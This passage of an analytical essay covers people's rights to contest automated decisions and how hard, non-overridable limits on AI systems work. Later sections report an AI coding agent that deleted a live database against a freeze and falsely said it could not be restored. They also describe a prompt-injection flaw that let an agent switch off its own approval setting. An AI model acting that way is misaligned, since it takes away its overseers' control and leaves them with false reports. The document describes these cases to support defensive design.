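Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A bank customer refused a loan by software can normally use these rights. The cleaner may not be able to, because a benefits agency would have to rely on a law that authorises automation, and that law sets the safeguards. If a caseworker is meaningfully involved in the refusal, Article 22 does not apply, and the cleaner depends on her country's ordinary procedure for appealing against official decisions. So an agency that improves its review before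 the decision can reduce the data protection rights claimants have after it. That is tolerable where the ordinary appeal is good, as it often is for public benefits, but a private company's customers may have no equivalent appeal.

Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*), so it still applies when a caseworker signs the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, but the affected person's own view counts in deciding whether it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 then entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation, but not to a new decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision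 effectively. That would at least rule out a letter that lists the agency's data sources but omits the busy month.

It is also unclear whether the right already applies. *Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the original start date as 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that this general date still stands and that the 2026 amendments delay the Act only for certain duties and types of system. Article 86 is among the remedies in the Act's chapter on market surveillance, not in the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that the cleaner could ask for an explanation today. But her right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for such systems do not apply until December 2027, so an agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then. Litigating that point might cost the agency much more than answering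 her request.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, has a fuller procedure. If a platform removes a trader's listing or suspends her account, it must give reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. She can complain free of charge, and the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay if she shows that it was wrong. If it refuses, she can go to a certified dispute settlement body or a court. Someone who reported illegal content that the platform left up can use the same procedure. Small platforms are generally exempt. The Act's weak point is its vague requirement that platforms handle complaints in a "timely" manner, since a seller whose account stays closed through December may have lost most of her year's income by the time she wins.

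The Platform Work Directive, which protects people such as couriers and drivers, comes closest to a complete right to contest a decision. A courier whose account is suspended must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority, and he can request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate him, and it must take steps to avoid similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. A separate article requires a human to make the initial decision to suspend or close an account.

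Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform but may be able to claim damages from the state.

### Brazil and Medicare Advantage

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law entitles people to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including those that define their credit or employment profiles, but it no longer requires a human reviewer. The law as passed in 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement, Congress tried to restore it, and the president vetoed the attempt in 2019. A Brazilian bank can therefore argue that a second program may review the first program's decision. A second program would be useful if it drew on different data, but it couldn't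 take account of circumstances such as a colleague's illness unless someone had given it a way to collect that information.

Medicare Advantage, the US programme under which private insurers cover older and disabled people, has an unusual safeguard. If an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The patient does not have to know about this stage or make the effort to request it. However, she still has to start the first appeal, and most patients never do.

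### What explanation the person is owed

An Austrian woman's dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led the EU's Court of Justice to define the explanation people need to contest an automated decision. A mobile operator refused her the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. When she tried to enforce that ruling, Vienna's city authorities refused because they thought the agency had already told her enough. She sued, and an administrative court had to determine what else the agency had to tell her. The information she did receive showed a very good credit standing, which conflicted with the assessment that she was not creditworthy.

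A court-appointed expert proposed that the agency disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU instead based the right to an explanation on its purpose, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It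 could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result.

An agency might tell a claimant with a right to this explanation, "If we had averaged your income over twelve months, your score would have been 58 and we would have proposed a grant." This is more useful to the cleaner than the formula because it identifies the mistake and the evidence that would correct it. But an agency can choose which change to mention, and "your score would have been 50 if you had two children" may be equally true and no use to her. The agency should report changes to the data it might have got wrong, not just any change that moves the score.

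Unlike a short explanation, the expert's list would also have let the woman verify that the agency was telling the truth, which she had good reason to doubt. The Court answered that she can check her data through the general right of access, and that the agency must explain any difference between the profile it showed her and the one that led to the refusal. This helps if she knows that two profiles exist. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation would usually need a regulator to discover that it is false.

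Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects further questions about when and how this consultation should happen, and more work for the authorities. The main danger for the affected person is delay. If an authority takes five months to examine the secret and the appeal period is one month, any explanation she receives will come too late for her appeal unless the deadline is suspended.

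The EU's pending reform of the GDPR could also affect these requests. According to EDRi, the Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse or charge for an access request because it is not exclusively about data protection. The cleaner wants her data to win rent support, so an agency could use that wording to refuse her request or charge for it. The Council's first compromise text was narrower and allowed refusal where the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention. EDRi opposes this too, and asks that, at the very least, a request should not count as abusive just because it is broad or gives no reasons. Preparing an appeal should clearly count as a legitimate purpose.

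### The argument for a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) make the fullest case for giving people a right to contest AI decisions. They observe that American proposals for governing AI mostly focused on measures applied in advance to whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. They argue for adding an individual right modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must treat people fairly before it takes something important from them.

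Their case rests partly on accuracy, since the affected person often knows the fact that the system lacks. It also rests on her right to answer an institution that judges her. Even an audit that finds every error wouldn't give the cleaner that chance, because it treats her as one of 780 files. Due process traditionally binds governments, and extending something like it to banks and employers is more controversial. The best reason to do so is that a refusal from a private lender can do as much damage as one from an agency, and the applicant has even less influence over how the lender decides.

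Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right that the person can invoke. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is a general standard for a procedure. The American law on credit card disputes is nearly the opposite. It defines what counts as a billing error, and a cardholder who disputes a charge in time may withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. The issuer must finish within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

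What a right to contest can achieve depends partly on substantive law, which is easy to overlook. A cleaner appealing a decision about rent support can win because the law defines who qualifies, so her appeal has a right answer. An applicant whom an AI system ranks 40th of 200 for a job can show that the system misread her degree, but no law entitles her to be 10th. For decisions like this, a right to contest can correct facts and expose discrimination, but it can do little about a judgement she merely thinks is poor.

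### What appeal figures can and cannot show

If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, then 80 people get a correction, 20 appeal and lose, and 900 never appeal. A perfect reviewer would raise the number of corrections only to 100. Tripling the number of people who appeal would raise it to 240 at the same success rate.

In Medicare Advantage, insurers must often approve a treatment before they will cover it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials, while about 3.6 million denials were never appealed.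 The figures cover all denials, whether or not an AI system was involved.

People choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case are probably more likely to do it, so it doesn't follow that 80.7% of the denials were wrong. The table shows two imaginary agencies whose reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals that people appeal | 60 | 30 |
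| Correct refusals | 700 | 950 |
| Correct refusals that people appeal | 14 | 7 |
| Successful appeals | 60 of 74 (81%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

Both agencies reverse 81% of appealed refusals, yet Agency A is wrong six times as often. The American figures allow an even wider range. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, between 9% and 98% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unchallenged ones were mistaken. The true share could be below 9% because, as KFF points out, a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a document. In that case the patient still waited, but the insurer's first answer was defensible given the file it had.

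For 2025, KFF found that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the standard denials that patients appealed. This figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier 80.7%, leaves out urgent requests and is an average weighted by enrolment, so it is not evidence of a fall. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate a 2025 equivalent of the earlier figure of 380,000 reversals. Reversal rates ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. A low rate might mean that an insurer issues denials carefully or that it is reluctant to reverse them, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

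An institution that wants to know its error rate has to check decisions nobody contested. It could pick 200 unappealed refusals at random and have an independent reviewer decide them again. If 40 were wrong, the error rate for unappealed refusals would be about 20%, give or take six percentage points. Adding the results of the appeals would give an estimate for all refusals.

### Whether appeals can correct the system

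Appeals also tend to correct errors one at a time, even when the errors share a cause. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals have the same cause as the cleaner's, an income figure taken from one busy month. Forty of those claimants appeal and 32 win. The agency pays the 32 but doesn't fix the software, so it refuses more people for the same reason next month. The 368 who remain unpaid probably include a disproportionate number of people who lack the time, confidence or command of official language to appeal.

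Defenders of appeals can reply that one successful appeal is enough to reveal the fault. If the agency then searches for every refusal in which a single month determined the income figure, it can correct all 400. Adding the 48 successful appeals among the other 600 people raises the total from 80 corrections to 448. The Platform Work Directive requires something close to this. Platforms must prevent similar decisions in future, but the directive does not explicitly require them to search through past ones.

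Institutions could learn from the decisions they reverse on appeal, but the American record suggests that many do not. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024. If they had been learning from these reversals, we would expect them to issue fewer denials of the kind that fail on appeal, and the reversal rate to fall. The rate could also stay high because new patients have missing documents, but an insurer that sees the same document missing every year could start asking for it at the outset.

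US federal inspectors have suggested that the automatic second stage also gives Medicare Advantage plans an incentive to look closely at a denial on the first appeal. This may help explain why they reverse a larger share of appealed denials than insurers in programmes without it. KFF puts that share at 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. If the inspectors are right, outside scrutiny improves the appeals but not necessarily the original decisions.

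An appeal can lead to a wider correction only if the reviewer records why the decision was wrong. Someone must then have the power to change the software and a duty to reopen similar cases. The agency should reopen them only in the claimants' favour, or people would have reason to fear a neighbour's appeal. It also needs its random audits, because nobody appeals against a mistaken grant. If the provider adjusted the system only in response to appeals, the system would gradually become more generous, whether or not that made it more accurate.

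### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little a right to contest may achieve if the affected person has to disprove the system's conclusion. Between 2016 and 2019 the government compared benefit recipients' declared income with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result. The calculation was simple and did not need AI.

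For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose her job and correctly declare no income while she claims benefits. Averaging the accurate annual figure over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she wrongly appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

Officials had previously tended to investigate such a mismatch themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to recipients asking them to explain it, often with payslips several years old. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the agency could raise a debt based on the average alone. Of 1,000 people who owe nothing, perhaps 300 have moved house, lost their payslips or worked for a business that has closed. All 300 would be given a debt if they had to disprove it, but none would if the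 agency had to prove it from the same evidence.

Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Recipients therefore had to check the notices themselves.

Some people did contest their debts and win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal to a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each ruling helped one person, and the scheme continued for more than two years. In November 2019 the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government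 had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

An agency can reasonably ask someone who applies for rent support to send recent payslips, because she has them and is asking for money. Demanding repayment is different, because the state is taking money from her based on its own inference and may be asking for records that no longer exist. A fair rule would let her cast doubt on the inference with a credible account, such as "I was unemployed from January", and then require the agency to obtain evidence of what she earned each fortnight.

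### When a correction comes too late

A successful appeal can restore money, but it may come too late to undo other harm. The EDPS notes that a system that selects people for arrest can do harm before anyone intervenes, even if officers release the suspect once a person has assessed the case. A tenant who wins her appeal in June does not get back the flat she lost in April. In Medicare Advantage, a patient whose denial is reversed may already have waited for care the insurer eventually accepted as necessary, and for some illnesses a delay limits what treatment can achieve.

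Suspending the decision during the appeal prevents some of this harm. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a hearing before disability benefits are stopped. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government.

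The agency can make that comparison roughly. If rent support is €600 a month and an appeal takes three months, continuing the payments costs €1,800 for each appeal that fails, assuming the agency recovers nothing. Each appeal that succeeds costs nothing extra, because the agency owed the money anyway. When 80% of appeals succeed, continuing the payments is worthwhile if three months without support does more than €450 of harm to someone who was entitled to it. Guaranteed payments would also attract weaker appeals. If that lowered the success rate to 40%, the threshold would rise to €2,700, which is still small compared with the harm of an eviction.

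Suspending a decision protects only people who were already receiving a payment, because the money keeps coming. The cleaner's claim was new, so suspending the agency's refusal would leave her with an undecided claim and no money. She would need a provisional payment, which the agency could limit to claimants with an eviction notice or serious rent arrears.

For some decisions, there is nothing to suspend or pay provisionally during a review. By the time a rejected job applicant proves that the software misread her degree, the employer has usually hired someone else. The employer can compensate her or invite her to apply again, but only a review before the rejection could have given her a chance at that job.

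## Operational constraints the system cannot override

The employer could guarantee such a review by giving its software no way to send a rejection. That would be an operational constraint the software could not change or bypass. Paragraph 103 of the Council of Europe's commentary and Recital 73 of the AI Act both call for such constraints where appropriate, but neither defines them or gives an example.

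### Three questions about a limit

Whether a limit is a constraint the system cannot override depends on what it limits, what enforces it and who may change it. Suppose the benefits agency wants its rent-support software never to refuse a claim by itself. The limit covers one action, recording a refusal in the claims database, and the database enforces it by rejecting any refusal from the software's account. Two administrators acting together can change the limit. If the software's account also had administrator rights, the software could lift the limit, so the limit would not qualify even if the software had never used those rights.

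Several other measures resemble a constraint on the system:

| Measure | Example | If the software tries to refuse a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | "Never refuse a claim yourself" | The refusal goes through |
| Trained tendency | The provider trained the model to leave refusals to people | The refusal goes through |
| Warning | The screen shows "No caseworker has read this file" | The refusal goes through unless somebody reacts |
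| Constraint on the system | The database rejects refusals from the software's account | Nothing happens, but a caseworker can still refuse |
| Constraint on everyone | The database rejects all refusals while an emergency ban is in force | Nothing happens, and a caseworker cannot refuse either |

Instructions and training affect how often the software attempts a refusal, while a constraint determines what happens when it does. If training reduced unwanted actions to 1 in 100,000, an agency with 1,000 claims a week would see about one every two years, but a company whose system takes a billion actions a year would see 10,000 a year. Researchers have also found that AI models sometimes act to get around the limits people set for them. Training is still useful because no set of constraints covers every harm.

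Hospital infusion pumps can have soft and hard dose limits. If a nurse enters a dose above the soft limit, the pump displays an alert, but the nurse can continue. Above the hard limit, the pump will not run until the nurse lowers the dose. A hard limit blocks more typing errors than an alert does, but it can also stop a doctor who has a good reason to exceed it.

Paragraph 103 requires that "the system itself" cannot override the constraint, but it leaves open which people may, so it does not settle which of these a designer should choose. Read literally, it would allow every trainee at the agency to lift the limit. People's power to change a limit can also be restricted. In Baum and Laux's example, a car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust the trigger distance beforehand, perhaps only within a range set by law.

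The phrase "built-in" is also hard to interpret, because if the check is part of the system, one part of the system is restricting another. The sensible reading is that the part that produces the outputs, usually a trained model, must have no control over the part that checks them. But a limit that a bank enforces on its own servers protects a customer at least as well as one built into the customer's payment software.

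### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard answer to the question of enforcement for more than fifty years. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. The Air Force had to assume that one of them might write a program to reach secret files. The study recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks has to meet three requirements:

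- **Nobody can tamper with it.** The rent-support software must have no means of editing the database's list of permissions.
- **It checks every attempt.** If the software can also refuse claims through a nightly file that the database accepts unchecked, the limit has a hole.
- **It is small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, or they cannot know that it meets the other two requirements.

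Anderson shows how the Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the time, fell short. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program called on the operating system, which mostly ran with that check suspended. One could count the operating system as part of the monitor, but it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. By contrast, in 2009 researchers completed a mathematical proof that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as specified.

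For AI systems, the main advantage of this design is that nobody has to understand the model. The database rejects a refusal from the software's account whether a model with billions of parameters or a ten-line script produced it. The model's reasons can't change the result, however persuasive they are, because the check doesn't use them as input.

Anderson warned that designers can rarely make a system secure by adding protection afterwards. An agency that gives its software full access to the database and later wants to stop it from issuing refusals must find every way the software could issue one. It would do better to start with an account that has no permissions and add the few the software needs.

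### Interlocks and dose limits

An interlock is a physical version of the same idea. It makes an action impossible until some condition holds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, describes one for movable guards, such as the door of a robot's cage. The interlock must prevent dangerous functions from starting until the door is closed, and must give a stop command when it opens. If any component of the guard is missing or fails, the dangerous functions must stop or be unable to start. Otherwise, a broken switch could remove the protection unnoticed.

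The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows why an independent limit matters. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) explains that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults, but it did no comparable harm because separate protective circuits prevented the machine from delivering the overdose. The manufacturer did not duplicate those circuits in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

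### Runtime assurance

A door is either open or closed, but whether a vehicle may safely accelerate depends on its speed and surroundings. Engineers deal with such cases through runtime assurance, in which a simple checker supervises a complex controller. Let *x* be the machine's present state, *u* the action the controller proposes, *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that would follow, and *S* a set of safe states. At every step, the checker applies this rule:

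- If *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*, the machine carries out *u*.
- Otherwise, it carries out a tested backup action.

For example, a driverless warehouse truck might be 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 5 metres per second. Its backup is to brake, which reduces its speed by 2 metres per second every second. A truck with speed *v* then needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, so *S* contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. The checker runs every half second.

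Suppose the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Half a second later the truck would be moving at 6 metres per second, 7.25 metres from the wall, and would need 9 metres to stop. The checker therefore rejects the proposal and the truck brakes. If the controller instead proposes to keep a steady speed, the truck would be 7.5 metres from the wall after half a second and would need 6.25 metres to stop, so the checker lets it continue.

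The hardest part is choosing *S*. A state belongs in *S* only if the backup can keep the machine safe from there onwards. If *S* included every state in which the truck has not yet hit the wall, the checker would have allowed the truck to accelerate, because a truck 7.25 metres from the wall has not hit it. Half a second later, no braking could have prevented a collision.

The US Air Force has used a system of this type on F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if a crash into the ground is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The complex controller here is often a pilot who has lost consciousness or track of the ground. A conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre.

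### A refusal that needs a caseworker

If only a caseworker's credentials can record a refusal, the constraint enforces prior review. The agency no longer relies on the software to pass refusals on, or on a manager to remember the rule. In Baum and Laux's terms, the caseworker is a gate, and the database blocks the refusal until she acts.

The constraint guarantees only that the refusal came from a caseworker's login. The caseworker may not have opened the file. She may have installed an AI assistant in her browser that works through the queue and clicks "refuse" for her. The database cannot distinguish the assistant's clicks from hers, so the agency has to require something the assistant cannot supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical key for each refusal.

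Software that cannot refuse a claim could still award the cleaner €0, mark her claim as withdrawn, or ask for another document every month. The simplest way to prevent this is to allow the software's account only to grant the full amount the rules prescribe or to send the claim to a caseworker. A timer outside the software's control should also alert a manager when a claim has waited too long.

### A payment agent with a limit of €500

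Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and its bank rejects any payment above €500. If a fault or a fraudulent invoice made the agent send €500 every second, the company would lose €1.8 million in an hour without ever breaking the limit. The bank also needs a cumulative limit. Let *p* be the proposed payment and *T* the total over the last 24 hours. The bank approves the payment only if:

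*p* ≤ 500 and *T* + *p* ≤ 2,000

For the limit to work, the bank has to calculate *T* itself, because an agent that reported its own total could report the wrong one. The window has to move with the clock. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could spend €2,000 at 23:59 and another €2,000 two minutes later. The limit should apply to the company's account, since ten agents with separate limits could spend €20,000 a day between them. When the bank approves a payment, it must immediately add the amount to *T*. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass when only one should.

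Even then, the agent can pay a fraudster €2,000 a day. If the company checks its account once a week, it can lose €14,000 before anybody notices. The constraint limits the loss, and the company has to decide whether it can afford that much.

### Rules for machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets legal limits on machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause such a machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

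Limits on a robot's movement space are much easier to enforce than limits on its task. A simple device can cut the power when a robot arm crosses a line, whatever the arm has learned. Whether the arm is still doing its defined task can be a matter of interpretation. If a parcel-sorting robot picks up a phone someone has dropped on the belt, no one can tell from its position alone whether it is still doing its task.

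The regulation is stricter than paragraph 103 about who may change the limits. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. People may run a machine with a guard removed for certain operations, but only if other restrictions replace the guard. For example, the dangerous parts may move only while someone keeps acting on a control, and only in conditions that reduce the risk. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, the manufacturer must follow one of the stricter assessment procedures, which involve an outside body.

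The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the high-risk duties for machinery to the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission must add them there by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for two years. However, the AI Act's duties for AI in other products start on the same day, so the delay comes from the general postponement, and moving machinery adds to it only if the Commission is late. Their worry that the new rules will be weaker is harder to dismiss, since nobody has seen the final text.

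Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. A rule limiting the forklift's movement space would not help, because the forklift is where it should be. They also complain that the driver has no record of what went wrong. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable a record of the software's safety decisions, kept for a year, but only so that they can prove compliance if an authority asks. The regulation gives the driver no right to see that record.

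### Limits on trading algorithms

Financial regulators have specified constraints in more detail than any AI law has. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm uses AI. Its rules on limits have applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*, and the UK kept a copy after leaving the EU.

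The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a firm to block orders that are unusually large or outside set prices, and to cap the number of messages it sends. The price limits apply to single orders and over a period, and every order counts towards the limits immediately. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee re-enables it. The payment agent needed the same details.

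On a point that paragraph 103 leaves open, the chapter allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it, so the trader cannot lift the limit alone.

Exchanges must enforce their own limits. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires trading venues to block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes. Wiener Börse's *Pre trade controls* describes how the Vienna exchange checks every order before it enters the order book. A fault in a trading firm's own checker does not disable the exchange's if the two share no software or settings.

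A warning can fail to stop an error if no hard limit backs it up. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The FCA reported in 2024 that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up without reading all the alerts in it, and the bank had no hard block that would have rejected the entire order.

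The position of the check matters too. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the faulty component, such as comparing them with the orders that had gone in. By Anderson's standard, the firm's other checks failed because orders did not have to pass through them to reach the market.

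### AI agents and the deleted database

AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools, which may let them edit files, send emails or run commands. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

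Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced, because the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same command would destroy only a test copy. The agent's work could still do damage when someone transfers it to the live application, so that step needs its own limit.

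A constraint on an agent also fails if the agent can edit it. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, after security researchers including Johann Rehberger reported it. Copilot normally needed the user's approval to run commands, but it could edit a project's files without approval, including the file with the setting that turned approval off. An attacker could get Copilot to change the setting and then run any command by hiding an instruction in a web page or a piece of code.

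Developers now enforce limits outside the model, for example with permission layers and sandboxes. A permission layer is a program between the model and its tools that checks each call against a list of rules. A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses the agent's programs can reach. In October 2025 Anthropic described a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can write only to approved folders, and its network traffic passes through a separate program that allows only approved sites. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with free network access could send out every file it can read, and one that could write anywhere might change the settings that confine it. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, which let the agent do more work without interruption.

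Permission rules are less useful when the same action can be right in some cases and wrong in others. An agent may need to email documents, but it should not follow an instruction hidden in one of them to email them to a stranger. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a system called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another reads the documents but cannot call any tools. As the program runs, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. If the recipient's address came from an untrusted document, the policy can block the email.

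CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. That drop of 7 percentage points is acceptable for a company whose agent handles payments, but may be too large for one whose agent summarises public news. The guarantee also extends only to what the policies cover, and people have to write those policies.

Writing the rules may be harder than enforcing them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a permission layer that checked agents' actions within milliseconds. Its rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks. When a language model wrote the household rules, they caught only about 71% of the risky actions. Enforcement worked equally well in both cases, but the model's rules omitted many of the dangers.

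Baum and Laux describe setting limits in advance as a different form of control, in which people ask whether they have adequately restricted the range of possible decisions rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. People will not learn which dangers the limits left out unless they also examine what the agents have done.

### Where constraints fall short

Some harms cannot be turned into a rule that a simple program can check. To apply the rule "Never refuse an eligible claimant", a checker would have to know who is eligible, and a benefits agency with such a checker would not need the rest of the system. The agency therefore has to restrict something it can observe, such as all refusals or only claims with conflicting income figures. Restricting all refusals holds back many correct ones, while restricting only claims with conflicting figures would miss a claimant whose only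 recorded income figure is wrong. Discrimination is even harder to check for, because each refusal can look reasonable on its own when the overall pattern is not.

A second AI model could act as the checker and assess matters that ordinary code cannot, but it would enforce the limit only most of the time. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to produce a harmful output. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a system that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Such a filter can be very useful, but the system can override it by varying its output until an attempt gets through.

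A constraint can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. Suppose the agency requires a caseworker to approve any grant above €700 a month. At first this holds back 70 of the week's 700 grants. Rents rise, nobody updates the figure, and three years later it holds back 280. At four minutes per grant, reviews grow from under 5 hours a week to almost 19, and claimants wait longer for money they are owed. The agency should give each limit a review date and count how often people approve what it blocks. If careful reviewers approve nearly everything, the limit is probably too tight. A limit can also be too narrow for an unusual case. For example, Utah's list of acne treatments is too narrow for a patient with skin cancer.

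Checkers depend on sensors and data that can be wrong. Suppose the warehouse truck's sensor reports 10 metres when the wall is only 7 metres away. The checker lets the truck keep a steady speed, and half a second later the truck has 4.5 metres left but needs 6.25 to stop. The truck hits the wall even though the checker followed its rule exactly. If the designers know that the sensor may be off by up to 3 metres, they can subtract 3 metres from every reading. The checker would then have made the truck brake in time, with less than a metre to spare. But when the sensor is right, the truck slows down earlier than it needs to, and a warehouse full of such trucks moves fewer goods.

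Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Engineers say a halted system is in a safe state if it causes no further harm. A robot arm that stops is usually in a safe state, but a driverless car that stops on a railway crossing is not. The cleaner's claim is not in a safe state either when the database blocks a refusal and no caseworker is available, because she still has no rent money. Like the truck, a constraint on refusals therefore needs a backup action, such as a provisional payment after two weeks.

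### How absolute is "cannot"?

No engineer can guarantee that a system will never override a limit. Anderson listed the conditions the reference monitor depends on: correct identification of users, physical protection of the computer, secure communications and working hardware. Each of these can fail. In 2015 researchers at Google showed that a program could change bits in memory it had no permission to touch by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring part of memory, and they used this to take control of the machine. The software's rules were intact, but they depended on hardware that did not work as expected.

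"Cannot" therefore makes sense only together with a list of assumptions. For the rent-support system, the full statement might be that its account cannot record a refusal as long as the database enforces its permissions, no other program passes on the account's requests, and no caseworker shares a login. That is less impressive than "cannot be overridden", but much more useful, because an auditor can check each condition. The agency can also test the limit directly:

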